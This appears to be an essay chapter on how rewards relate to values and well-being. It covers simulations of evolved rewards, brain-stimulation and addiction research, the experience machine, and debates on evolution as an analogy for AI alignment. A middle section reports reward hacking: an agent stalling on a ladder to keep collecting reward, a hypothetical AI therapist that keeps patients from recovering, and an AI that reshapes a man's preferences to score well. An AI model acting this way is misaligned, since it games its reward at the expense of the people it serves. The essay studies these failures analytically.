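Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the same framework to study why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they would like. They gave agents a reward of the form

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the reward from the task, such as 1 for being at the food. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, so the second term, which represents habituation, shrinks as the agent comes to expect a good result. The third term compares r with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the agent the most task reward over its life.

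Agents lived on a 7 by 7 grid with food, poison and squares that were hard to leave. The table gives the average task reward for the best agent of each type:

| World | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
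| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped in all three worlds, mainly because it made agents explore. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 starts at one end of a row of four squares, with food at the other end. An empty square gives it a reward of −0.95, so it soon assigns that square a negative value. Unvisited squares still have a value of zero, so it moves on until it reaches the food, which gives it 0.05. An agent that receives only the task reward gets zero on every empty square and has no reason to go forwards rather than back.

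Habituation by itself made little difference until the food moved. An agent that has only the task reward and has stayed at the food for a long time values that square at close to 100, because it expects a reward of 1 at every future step, discounted by 1 per cent per step. When the food disappears, this estimate falls slowly, and the agent keeps waiting. With comparison alone, the estimate never rises above about 5, and with habituation as well it levels off at about 1. Both of these agents are also disappointed when they find no food, so they leave sooner. Rayo and Becker explained habituation and comparison by the limited precision of feelings, whereas this explanation is about learning, and both could be right.

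High aspirations can also do harm. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, the comparison agent kept revisiting empty squares near its starting point and assigned them ever lower values. Reaching the food returned it to that area, so it began to avoid the food, sometimes taking three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding habituation prevented this, because the agent's expectations for the empty squares fell low enough that getting zero was better than expected. Dubey and colleagues also found that agents choosing among very similar options remained dissatisfied without doing any better.

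They treated the reward f that an agent received at each moment as its happiness. By this measure, the agents that earned the most task reward were moderately unhappy over their lives. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 was happy on every empty square and would probably never find the food.

Dubey and colleagues call their definition of happiness very simple, and it partly guarantees their result, because an agent whose reward is r minus a positive constant must score lower than one whose reward is r if both have the same experiences. The simulations also show that this dissatisfaction can be useful. But subtracting a constant does not change which behaviour is best in a task that goes on indefinitely, so in a stable world the comparison agent's dissatisfaction helps it only while it is still learning. Once it knows the best route to the food, it would do just as well without the aspiration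 level, and by this measure it would be happier. If human dissatisfaction works similarly, its usefulness to our ancestors is a poor reason for someone with a comfortable life to keep it.

### Letting rewards evolve

In these experiments, researchers searched the possible reward functions and picked the best. Natural selection cannot do that, and it may leave a population with rewards that are far from optimal. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let rewards evolve in a population without picking the best ones themselves.

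In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, agents move around a two-dimensional space and gain energy by eating. They lose energy all the time, and faster when they move vigorously. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child inherits its parent's rewards for food and for movement, with small random changes, and learns how to behave from scratch. The rewards start close to zero. The researchers ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

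A clearly positive reward for food evolved in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya expected movement to become slightly unpleasant, like fatigue, because it uses energy. That happened in three runs, but in the other two a large positive reward for movement evolved. They suggest that this reward gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food, though it may make experienced foragers waste energy. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

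The rewards also depended on how hard it was to survive. In a smaller space, where food was easier to find, the reward for food rarely became large and the reward for movement showed no clear trend. Agents could survive there almost regardless of what they found rewarding, so selection had little effect.

When Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food that agents could distinguish from normal food, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating the poison. They survived anyway, and their reward for normal food was larger. Random changes in the simulation can move a reward far from zero if selection against them is weak, so the reward for poison may have had no benefit. Five runs are too few to show how often this would happen, and real animals have many more ways to detect and avoid poison. But the result is a reason not to assume that an evolved reward must have been useful. Someone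 who defends a human drive by arguing that selection would have removed it if it were harmful needs evidence that selection on it was strong.

### When an agent settles for the means

A reward for opening boxes helps an agent eat, but an agent can also get so much reward from intermediate steps that it never reaches the goal. Dabney and Barto found a simple case of this when they asked why designers do not reward agents for being in promising situations. They calculated the value of every square in a three-room grid, which is higher closer to the goal, and used those values as rewards. The agent circled near one square short of the goal and did no better than an agent with random negative rewards.

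Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a small reward for the means can have this effect. In their three-state example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching a second state, which is a means to the goal and has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward, M. After the goal it returns to the common state.

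Suppose that M is 100 and that the agent spends 98 steps on average in the common state. A full round then takes 100 steps, and the agent earns

(100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 per step.

If the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1, a full round earns 105/100 = 1.05 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and by the designer's real standard it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average. A mistaken reward of just over 1, about a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would be enough to keep it there.

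The general theorem covers reward functions that mix the true reward with the value of each state. Any share of value, however small, leaves the agent with the worst possible average true reward if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state example. They expect similar failures elsewhere when an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily repeat some step towards them.

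An AI may learn such a mixture from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from choices systematically makes this mistake when people choose partly because of what comes later. In their simplest case, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

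They give a real example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, where it could keep collecting reward. Finishing the level would have ended the game. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder that gets a reward whenever a patient resists washing their hands for a minute. It never asks patients to resist for longer, because a cured patient would leave. Developers have seen related problems, known as reward hacking, in language models.

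Evolved rewards also encourage means to an end, as Marklund and colleagues note. This did not ruin the box-opening agent's performance, perhaps because a half-open box opened fully after one step, and the agent had to wait for it to close before it could collect the reward again. The search had also rejected reward functions that left the agent too busy to eat. Natural selection should work similarly against distractions that seriously lower fitness.

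A safer way to reward progress is to reward the change in value from one square to the next. Dabney and Barto also tried this, together with a reward for the goal, and the agent did very well. If it walked in a circle, it lost on the way back what it had gained on the way towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in 1999 that rewards of this kind, called shaping rewards, do not change which behaviour is best. But animals' built-in rewards do not seem to be of this kind. Singh and colleagues point out that the effect of shaping rewards fades as an agent learns, while an animal's built-in rewards for play and exploration last. They also argue that an agent with lasting limitations may need a lasting change in its behaviour, as the forgetful bird did.

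Past selection also gives little protection when the environment changes, as with the taste for sugar. Animals do have some defence, because hunger fades with eating and pleasures become less exciting with repetition. In Marklund and colleagues' example, by contrast, the reward for the means is the same on every visit. An AI that used human evolved rewards as its target could get around these defences by finding or inventing new things to offer people. A more capable AI could take people further from the conditions in which following those rewards had helped meet their other needs.

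Whether that would be bad for people depends on which goal they missed. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the goal is what the human really wants. For evolved rewards, the corresponding goal is fitness, which many people do not much want to maximise. Someone who spends every evening on crosswords may be acting on a curiosity that evolved because it helped their ancestors find food and escape danger. If they enjoy the puzzles and neglect nothing they care about, they have no reason to regret that the puzzles don't lead to more descendants.

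## Experiments on whether what is rewarding is also good

The person who enjoys crosswords would have more reason for regret if the puzzles were highly rewarding without being good for them. Butlin asks whether a whole life that scored highly on a person's own reward function would be good for that person. AI designers need an answer because an AI could learn what people value from their choices, their desires, their considered judgements, or the reward function from which they learned to value other things.

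By Butlin's criterion, a set of values is a good target only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for the person living it. He does not choose between theories of well-being. As a rough test, he uses a list of things that many philosophers think are good for people, including pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and excellence in work or play. He advises caution about any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experiences or direct brain stimulation.

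### Why a high-reward life might be good

Butlin regards the reward function as more fundamental than learned values, which depend on a person's circumstances. If people can get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships, a high-reward life would include good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Butlin expects that such a life would also be happy. The goods most likely to be missing from it are knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities.

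But curiosity also seems to be an innate reward, and some researchers explain part of it by proposing that progress in learning is rewarding. If so, television static is dull because nobody can learn to predict it, and a tune becomes dull once a listener knows every note. The most rewarding activities would be those just difficult enough to learn from. Butlin infers that a high-reward life would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities, and suggests other innate rewards may add achievement and excellence.

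This argument works only if people cannot easily get the rewards without the goods. If a flatterer's praise were as rewarding as a friend's, a life with many flatterers and no friends could score highly. Similarly, a video game could provide steady progress in a skill the player doesn't want.

### Electrical stimulation of the brain

In the early 1950s, James Olds was applying brief electric currents to the brain of a rat in an open field when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would work to stimulate themselves. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's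 *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

*Dopamine and Beyond* recounts that rats will choose this stimulation over food and water. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* adds that they will run uphill over hurdles or endure foot shocks to reach the lever. It also repeats an unpublished story about a macaque that would not let go of the device that triggered its electrode until a mechanic used an aircraft's landing-gear motor to pull the device away. The effect depends on where the electrode is. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 sites, avoided stimulation at 11 and did neither at the rest.

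The name "wireheading" for this behaviour comes from science fiction. AI researchers now use it more broadly, for obtaining a reward signal without the thing the signal normally stands for. The rat at the lever gets a signal that affects its behaviour as food would, but no food.

Butlin takes up an argument by Andrew Barto that whether such a rat has a high-reward life depends on what counts as the agent. In standard reinforcement learning theory, the agent receives its reward signal from its environment, whereas an animal's brain has to generate its own. Barto concludes that the theory's agent corresponds to something inside the animal's head, and that the rest of the brain is part of the agent's environment. For such an agent, a current that produces the signal is as real a source of reward as a meal. A designer could avoid this result by defining human reward in terms of things outside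 the head, such as meals and friendships, but would then have to decide which of them count.

### Human patients with electrodes

Starting in the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients and let some of them stimulate themselves by pressing a button. The best-known, patient B-19, was a 24-year-old man whom Heath was trying to cure of depression and attraction to men. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that he stimulated himself about 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current made B-19 feel pleasure, alertness and warmth.

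Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, went back to Heath's account and found no statement by B-19 that the stimulation was pleasant. The stimulation made him want sex and more stimulation, but it did not substitute for sex. They suspect that most "pleasure electrodes" produce a strong desire with little or no pleasure. Olds, in his last publication, left open whether the sites he had discovered shared anything like pleasure.

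A 1991 experiment on rats had raised the same suspicion. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated a site in the hypothalamus that rats would work to activate, and the rats ate at least four times as much as usual. If the current had made food taste better, the rats should have shown more of the facial reactions that sweet tastes normally produce, such as licking their lips. They did not, and some gaped and shook their heads at pure sugar as if it were bitter.

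More recent patients have also described desires without pleasure. In a 2008 study of depression, surgeons placed electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives dopamine from the midbrain. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. But during stimulation, one man remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to visit it. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years.

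These desires do not seem bad for the people who had them. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes theories on which a desire counts as a person's own, for purposes of autonomy, if they endorse it, for instance because they believe its object is worth having. The woman might well endorse her wish to go bowling, even though electrical stimulation prompted it. By contrast, a patient with an electrode in another brain area began binge shopping and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money.

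Some stimulation does seem to produce intense pleasure. *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* (Picard, 2023) studies patients whose seizures begin with bliss, a sense of unity with the world and a feeling that everything is clear. Surgeons have reproduced these feelings in at least six such patients by stimulating the front of the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. One of the patients, quoted in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, described a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating and a sweet shiver". *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation* (Picard, Mulatti and colleagues) reports that stimulation also produced ecstatic feelings in three people who had never had ecstatic seizures. Earlier reports had described only two such people. Stimulating the same region in many other patients has no such effect, but these cases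 show that the pleasure a wirehead would want is physically possible, at least briefly and in some people.

### Wanting and liking

Butlin is also pessimistic because nobody is sure how pleasure and reward are related. If they are the same thing, a high-reward life is at least a pleasant one. But neuroscientists now have good evidence that an animal can be drawn more strongly to something without enjoying it more.

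Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that in the 1980s most researchers, including themselves, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. To test this, Berridge's group used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when a sweet solution was put in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting a reward but not for liking it.

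Studies of people have found similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards, including cocaine, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes normally.

The brain mechanisms for liking are smaller than those for wanting and rely on different chemicals. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a site of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug at least doubles the number of pleased reactions to sugar. Extra dopamine at the same site makes the rat want to eat more but does not change these reactions.

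Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. They propose that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, and that this sensitivity can last for years. Wanting therefore grows while liking stays the same or declines. In one ten-year study, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

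People can even work for a drug without noticing any effect. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a very low dose of cocaine. They reported no pleasure from the dose, it caused no detectable change in heart function, and they said both buttons were worthless. Many insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had kept choosing the cocaine. An AI that inferred people's values from their behaviour would conclude that the cocaine button mattered to them.

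The side effects of some medicines for Parkinson's disease are evidence that dopamine causes some of these urges. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, sometimes including compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Before treatment, people with the disease are less likely than others to have such addictions.

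The most extreme case is an experiment in which rats could touch a rod that gave them a mildly painful shock. Ordinary rats avoided the rod after one or two shocks. In other rats, the experimenters stimulated the amygdala, which activates the circuits for wanting, whenever the rat encountered the rod. These rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the experimenters paired the stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse. Robinson and Berridge think few human addictions, if any, involve wanting something the person does not like at all.

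Other researchers give more weight to withdrawal, habit or impaired self-control. Robinson and Berridge agree that all of these can contribute, but they doubt that withdrawal is the main cause of addiction, because it fades within weeks and people often relapse long afterwards. They also doubt that habit is the main cause, because people with addictions are very ingenious in finding money and dealers. Most people who try an addictive drug do not become addicted. For heroin, Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent do.

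It is also unclear how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that many of the exceptions involve drugs, disease or artificial interference with dopamine. In *Touch Satiety*, people were stroked for up to 50 minutes and rated the experience. Those who found the touch more pleasant also wanted it more, with a correlation of 0.91. This correlation compares people's average ratings, so it does not show that wanting and liking always change together within one person, but it suggests that what people want is usually a fair guide to what they enjoy.

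The exceptions matter more to someone designing an AI to maximise reward than to someone choosing what to eat, because a capable AI would search for whatever raises the score most, and very high scores are likely to be among the exceptions.

### Exaggerated cues

An electrode bypasses the senses, but animals can also respond too strongly to things they see or taste. In the mid-twentieth century the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied how herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. Chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Redness, contrast and shape trigger the pecking, and the rod exaggerated these features beyond those of any natural bill. Similarly, oystercatchers, a type of wading bird, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

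Many writers have suggested that modern snack foods affect people in a similar way. The best-known controlled test of such foods is a 2019 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks and ate mostly ultra-processed food, such as packaged and ready-made meals, for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they liked. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, and they gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost the same amount on the other.

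The participants rated the two diets as similarly pleasant, so extra enjoyment does not seem to explain the extra eating. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and much of that food had more calories per bite. The trial shows that people can eat more without liking the food more, but it does not show that the food worked like Tinbergen's red rod. It was also too short to show how the diet would affect health over several years.

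Unreliable rewards can be similarly attractive. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which rats were more attracted to a cue that led to a reward half the time than to one that always did, even though the reliable cue signalled a better prospect. They suggest this may help explain why people find it hard to stop gambling.

Responding to an exaggerated cue can be harmless. A cartoon face with enormous eyes probably appeals to people because they evolved to find babies endearing, and most people who enjoy cartoons are no worse off for it. The oystercatcher that sits on the giant egg is worse off because it leaves its own eggs to get cold. An exaggerated cue is therefore a reason to check what a person is giving up, but it is not enough to show whether the reward is good for them.

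### Whether people have one reward function

Butlin is still unsure whether people have a single reward function, because they seem to learn values through several systems. The standard evidence comes from experiments where a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then makes the food repulsive by pairing it with illness. Rats that had only a little training then press less, as if they know what the lever leads to, but rats that had a lot of training often keep pressing for food they will not eat. A common explanation is that one system plans by predicting outcomes, while another repeats whatever has worked before. Robinson and Berridge object that researchers are too quick to call persistent behaviour a habit, since an intense desire could also persist after its object has lost its value.

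Even if the common explanation is right, the lever experiments do not rule out that both systems learn from the same reward function. The habit system's estimate of the food's value would then be out of date, but both systems would still have the same standard for what is rewarding.

Another experiment suggests that rewards depend heavily on the state of the body. In 2013, Berridge's laboratory taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they learned to shrink from it. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them short of salt, a condition they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. An estimate of the lever's value based only on past rewards would still have been negative, so the rats' brains must have combined what they had learned with their new need.

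A reward function can take such needs into account by assigning different numbers to salt in different states, as the best functions in Singh and colleagues' simulations did with hunger. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed a larger change in a 2019 article, *Where Does Value Come From?* They point out that a program learning a video game receives its score from outside, whereas people have to work out for themselves how well they are doing. On their account, people carry internal goals, which range from a comfortable body temperature to finishing a degree, and an outcome is valuable to the extent that it brings them closer to a goal. In the simplest version,

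reward = distance from the goal before − distance from the goal after.

This works like a shaping reward: a student who writes three chapters gets 3, and if she then deletes them she gets −3.

This version would be an odd measure of a whole life. If the goals stay fixed, the intermediate steps cancel out, and the total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. Someone who was warm, safe and well fed from birth to old age would score zero, while someone who was miserable until a rescue on their last day would score highly. A better measure would add up how close the person was to their goals throughout life. But people can also change their goals, so they could improve their score by giving up on the degree. Whether that would be good for them depends on which goals are worth having, which the distance does not measure.

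An AI might also change what a person finds rewarding. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "reward function" for a person's current way of evaluating their life. In one example, an AI serves the initial wishes of a man named Derek by getting him to become a poet and encouraging him to remain one. By then, Derek's evaluations have changed, and being a poet is worth −10 to him at every step. The AI gets a perfect score by his original standard while he is constantly unhappy. Judging the AI by his current evaluations would not clearly be safer, since it could then try to turn him into someone who is easily pleased.

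### The experience machine

Butlin's test about simulated lives comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank, unaware that the experiences were unreal. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, because they also want to actually write the novel and have the friend.

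In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 77 per cent said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might refuse to enter an experience machine mainly because they prefer the life they already have. In a 2010 study, he told students to imagine they had been living in such a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. If people cared above all about contact with reality, most should have wanted to leave. When De Brigard said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent wanted to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent wanted to stay. When he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only half wanted to leave.

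The prison version shows little by itself, since someone can value reality and still prefer an illusion to a cell. The Monaco version is more informative, because half the participants turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But they may have stayed because they were attached to particular people and plans in the simulated life, which is not quite the same as a bias towards whatever is familiar. The other half chose to leave, so the result does not show that reality doesn't matter to people.

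Later studies have tried to remove the attachment. Dan Weijers asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent much of their life in an experience machine, and the large majority against the machine disappeared. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to be connected to a machine, and more willing still to take a pill that improved how well they functioned. Part of the resistance to Nozick's offer therefore seems to come from the idea of being physically connected to a machine.

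These surveys also ask what people would choose, which can differ from what they think would be best for them. A mother might believe that she would have a better life in the machine but still refuse because her children need her. Her refusal would count against the machine in the survey, but it is not evidence against the view that a good life is a pleasant one.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it. They can accept most of the evidence against reward, because their claim is about pleasure. *Can they Feel?* describes pleasure, on a common-sense understanding, as the feature of experiences that makes them good and attractive. The experiments on wanting and liking suggest that an experience can have one of these properties without the other. A hedonist cares about how an experience feels, and can say that the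 rats at the shock rod had bad lives because they wanted something that hurt.

A hedonist has to accept that a life in Nozick's experience machine could be excellent. Hedonists usually argue that people are reluctant to enter it because they are attached to the status quo, an explanation De Brigard's results give some support, or because of evolution, since ancestors who were content to imagine food would have starved. The evolutionary defence is risky for a hedonist because selection explains the belief that pleasure is good just as easily.

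Neuroscience may be a problem for hedonists who, like John Stuart Mill, think that some pleasures, such as those of poetry, are better in kind than others, such as those of drinking. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* considers whether all pleasant experiences are pleasant because they activate the same brain circuits or whether different pleasures have different mechanisms. If the circuits are the same, it is harder to see how poetry could be better than drink purely as pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach report large overlaps in the brain activity associated with food, sex, drugs, music and friendship, but caution that brain scans may be too coarse to pick up small differences.

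Hedonists also have trouble measuring pleasure. Researchers infer a rat's pleasure from its face, but Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that such reactions can occur without conscious feeling. In one experiment, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it than after neutral faces, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. If a reaction like this can occur without feeling, a hedonist has no reason to count it as good for anyone, and an AI that maximised smiles or lip-licking might produce no felt pleasure. Asking people how they feel does not fully solve the problem, because Berridge also cites evidence that people misreport their feelings and that paying attention to a pleasure can reduce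 it.

Better measurements could show how much pleasure a life contains, but not whether pleasure is all that matters in it. Surveys of what people would choose are more relevant to that question for a constructivist such as Street, though she would want to know what people would say after reflection. For a realist, surveys show only what people believe about it.

Picard's patients illustrate the disagreement. She thinks their bliss comes from a feeling of certainty, and suggests that the seizure interrupts the brain's signals that its predictions were wrong. If she is right, they feel as if they understand everything, although they have learned nothing. Some of them value the experience greatly, and one no longer fears death. A hedonist would count those seconds among the best of the patient's life. Someone who uses Butlin's list would agree about the pleasure, but would not say that the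 patient had gained knowledge.

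## What the human case shows about getting values from rewards

Some writers on AI look at human evolutionary history as a whole, rather than at laboratory experiments on how rewards affect particular animals and people. Over millions of years, selection for reproductive success produced creatures who care about friendship, music and justice. No other known process has produced human values, so both optimists and pessimists about AI cite this one.

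Natural selection produced the evolved reward function, and each person acquires values by learning with it. Things can go wrong at either stage:

| | From fitness to rewards | From rewards to values |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Natural selection, over many generations | Learning, over one lifetime |
| What changes | Genes, which help to build reward circuits | A person's habits, beliefs and desires |
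| Example of a mismatch | Enjoying a sweetener that has no calories | Refusing a drug that would be highly rewarding |
| Nearest equivalent in AI | Choosing a reward function and a type of network | Training the network |

Many disputes about the human case arise because one side is discussing fitness and the other reward. The claim that humans do not want what shaped them could mean that people don't try to maximize their number of descendants, or that they don't try to maximize their reward. Both are true of most people, but they have different causes and different implications for AI.

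### The pessimistic reading

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AIs would probably end up with goals that nobody intended. Human evolution is one of their main precedents. Selection favoured people who reproduced, but it produced people who want sex and will take a pill to avoid pregnancy. It also favoured eating energy-rich food, yet people now put artificial sweetener in their coffee.

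*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why this happens. To store nuts only as a means of having descendants, a squirrel would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before they had brains that could do this, so they evolved an urge to hide nuts instead. The urge is crude, and in the few studies that exist, squirrels lost more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hid. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network during training, also favours whatever improves behaviour most easily.

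They do not think this makes human desires worthless. They say that love is no less precious for being a by-product, and that people have no duty to become fitness maximisers. But people are happy with how evolution turned out partly because they are the result. The developers of an AI would be setting the rewards, as evolution did, and might not like the values that resulted.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, applies the argument to kindness. People wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Their brains did not fully separate the imitation from their own feelings, they suggest, so imagining another person's pain hurt a little. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about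 people in some other way. Intelligent aliens might also lack general kindness if, for example, they evolved a precise sense of who shared 50 per cent of their genes and who shared only 12.5 per cent.

Accidents of culture also shape human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made everyone played an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that every cultural path would have led people to value everyone equally. This history is open to dispute, because the belief was neither enough to end slavery nor the only motive for ending it. Christian states ran the Atlantic slave trade for centuries, and enslaved people in Haiti overthrew slavery to win their own freedom.

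If kindness did depend on such accidents, an AI could easily fail to develop it. But the history of one species shows only one way kindness can arise, not how many others there are.

### Whether people still want what selection favoured

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk and psychology, disputes the premise that evolution optimised people for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths chooses which moths may mate. Each copy of the gene for pale colouring then contributes an average of 45 copies to the next generation, and each copy of the dark version contributes 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two versions, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

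In nature, the trait that selection favours also keeps changing. Dark moths became common in English cities when factory soot gave them better camouflage, and pale moths became common again when pollution fell. Sotala concludes that we should ask whether people still pursue the specific things selection led their ancestors to pursue.

Sotala thinks people have mostly kept the desires that evolution gave them. Most people still want sex, want children and want to look after them. Contraception is new, but people limited family size long before it, sometimes by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can work, tend to have larger families than foragers. So people seem to have always weighed having children against other things they cared about.

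A commenter replied that a breeder chooses a colour and fitness follows from that choice, whereas wild moths of one colour spread because they survive better. If the favoured colour changes whenever survival requires it, then survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than any colour does. The commenter also thinks abstract drives can lead to completely new behaviour. Curiosity once led people to test which plants were edible, and now leads them to launch rockets.

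Sotala answers that people from the distant past would still understand modern people's motives. They might not follow how doctors eradicated smallpox, but they would probably have cheered because they had lost relatives to disease. Sotala accepts that an AI's drives could have unforeseen effects in new circumstances, but denies that human history shows behaviour changing beyond recognition.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Most parents still love their children, which is a success if selection favoured that love. But if selection favoured having many descendants, a couple who love their only child are doing worse than they could. The difference matters to an AI developer because an assistant could keep exactly the drive that training gave it and still have effects the developer never wanted.

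In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges the outcome by population size. He argues that intelligence enormously increased the human population, and that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. However, a species that died out soon after becoming intelligent might have left no ruins. *The evolution argument sucks*, an essay from 2026, adds that a stronger urge to reproduce might have led to fewer people today, if it had left our ancestors less time for the work that eventually produced modern industry, though the essay describes this as one of its more speculative points.

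### Many specific drives

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, also thinks evolution has mostly succeeded. Animals' brains can perceive and plan, which genes cannot, yet animals usually act in ways that spread their genes. Miller compares the genes' problem to the one people would face with an AI much more intelligent than they are.

He illustrates the problem with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each simulated creature inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions and changed with experience, and the other scored situations as good or bad and stayed the same for life. A creature with a bad scoring network got steadily better at doing harmful things, such as running towards predators. Only selection over many generations could improve the scoring.

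Miller argues that selection gave animals many specific motivations rather than one general measure of success. Animals inherit preferences about a mate's species, age, health and relatedness, along with separate drives for finding food, avoiding predators and caring for offspring. An animal cannot learn whom to mate with by counting its grandchildren, because that information comes far too late, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. Miller also suspects that rivals could more easily manipulate an animal with a single general measure, and that the animal could more easily cheat by satisfying the measure without doing anything useful. He is therefore sceptical of a single master formula for AI, and advises researchers to work on separate problems, such as preventing cyberattacks and making a household robot safe with children.

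Miller does not find evolution's success very reassuring, because it took 540 million years and an immense number of deaths. Byrnes replied that natural selection solves every problem by trial and error, so the number of failures is not evidence of whether an engineer would find the problem hard. He also pointed out that separate drives have to be weighed together somewhere, since a person deciding between the gym and the television will do only one of them. This matters for using evolved rewards as the standard for values, because a list of drives does not determine which should take priority when they conflict, and natural selection balanced them in a way that served fitness.

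### Which stage resembles training an AI

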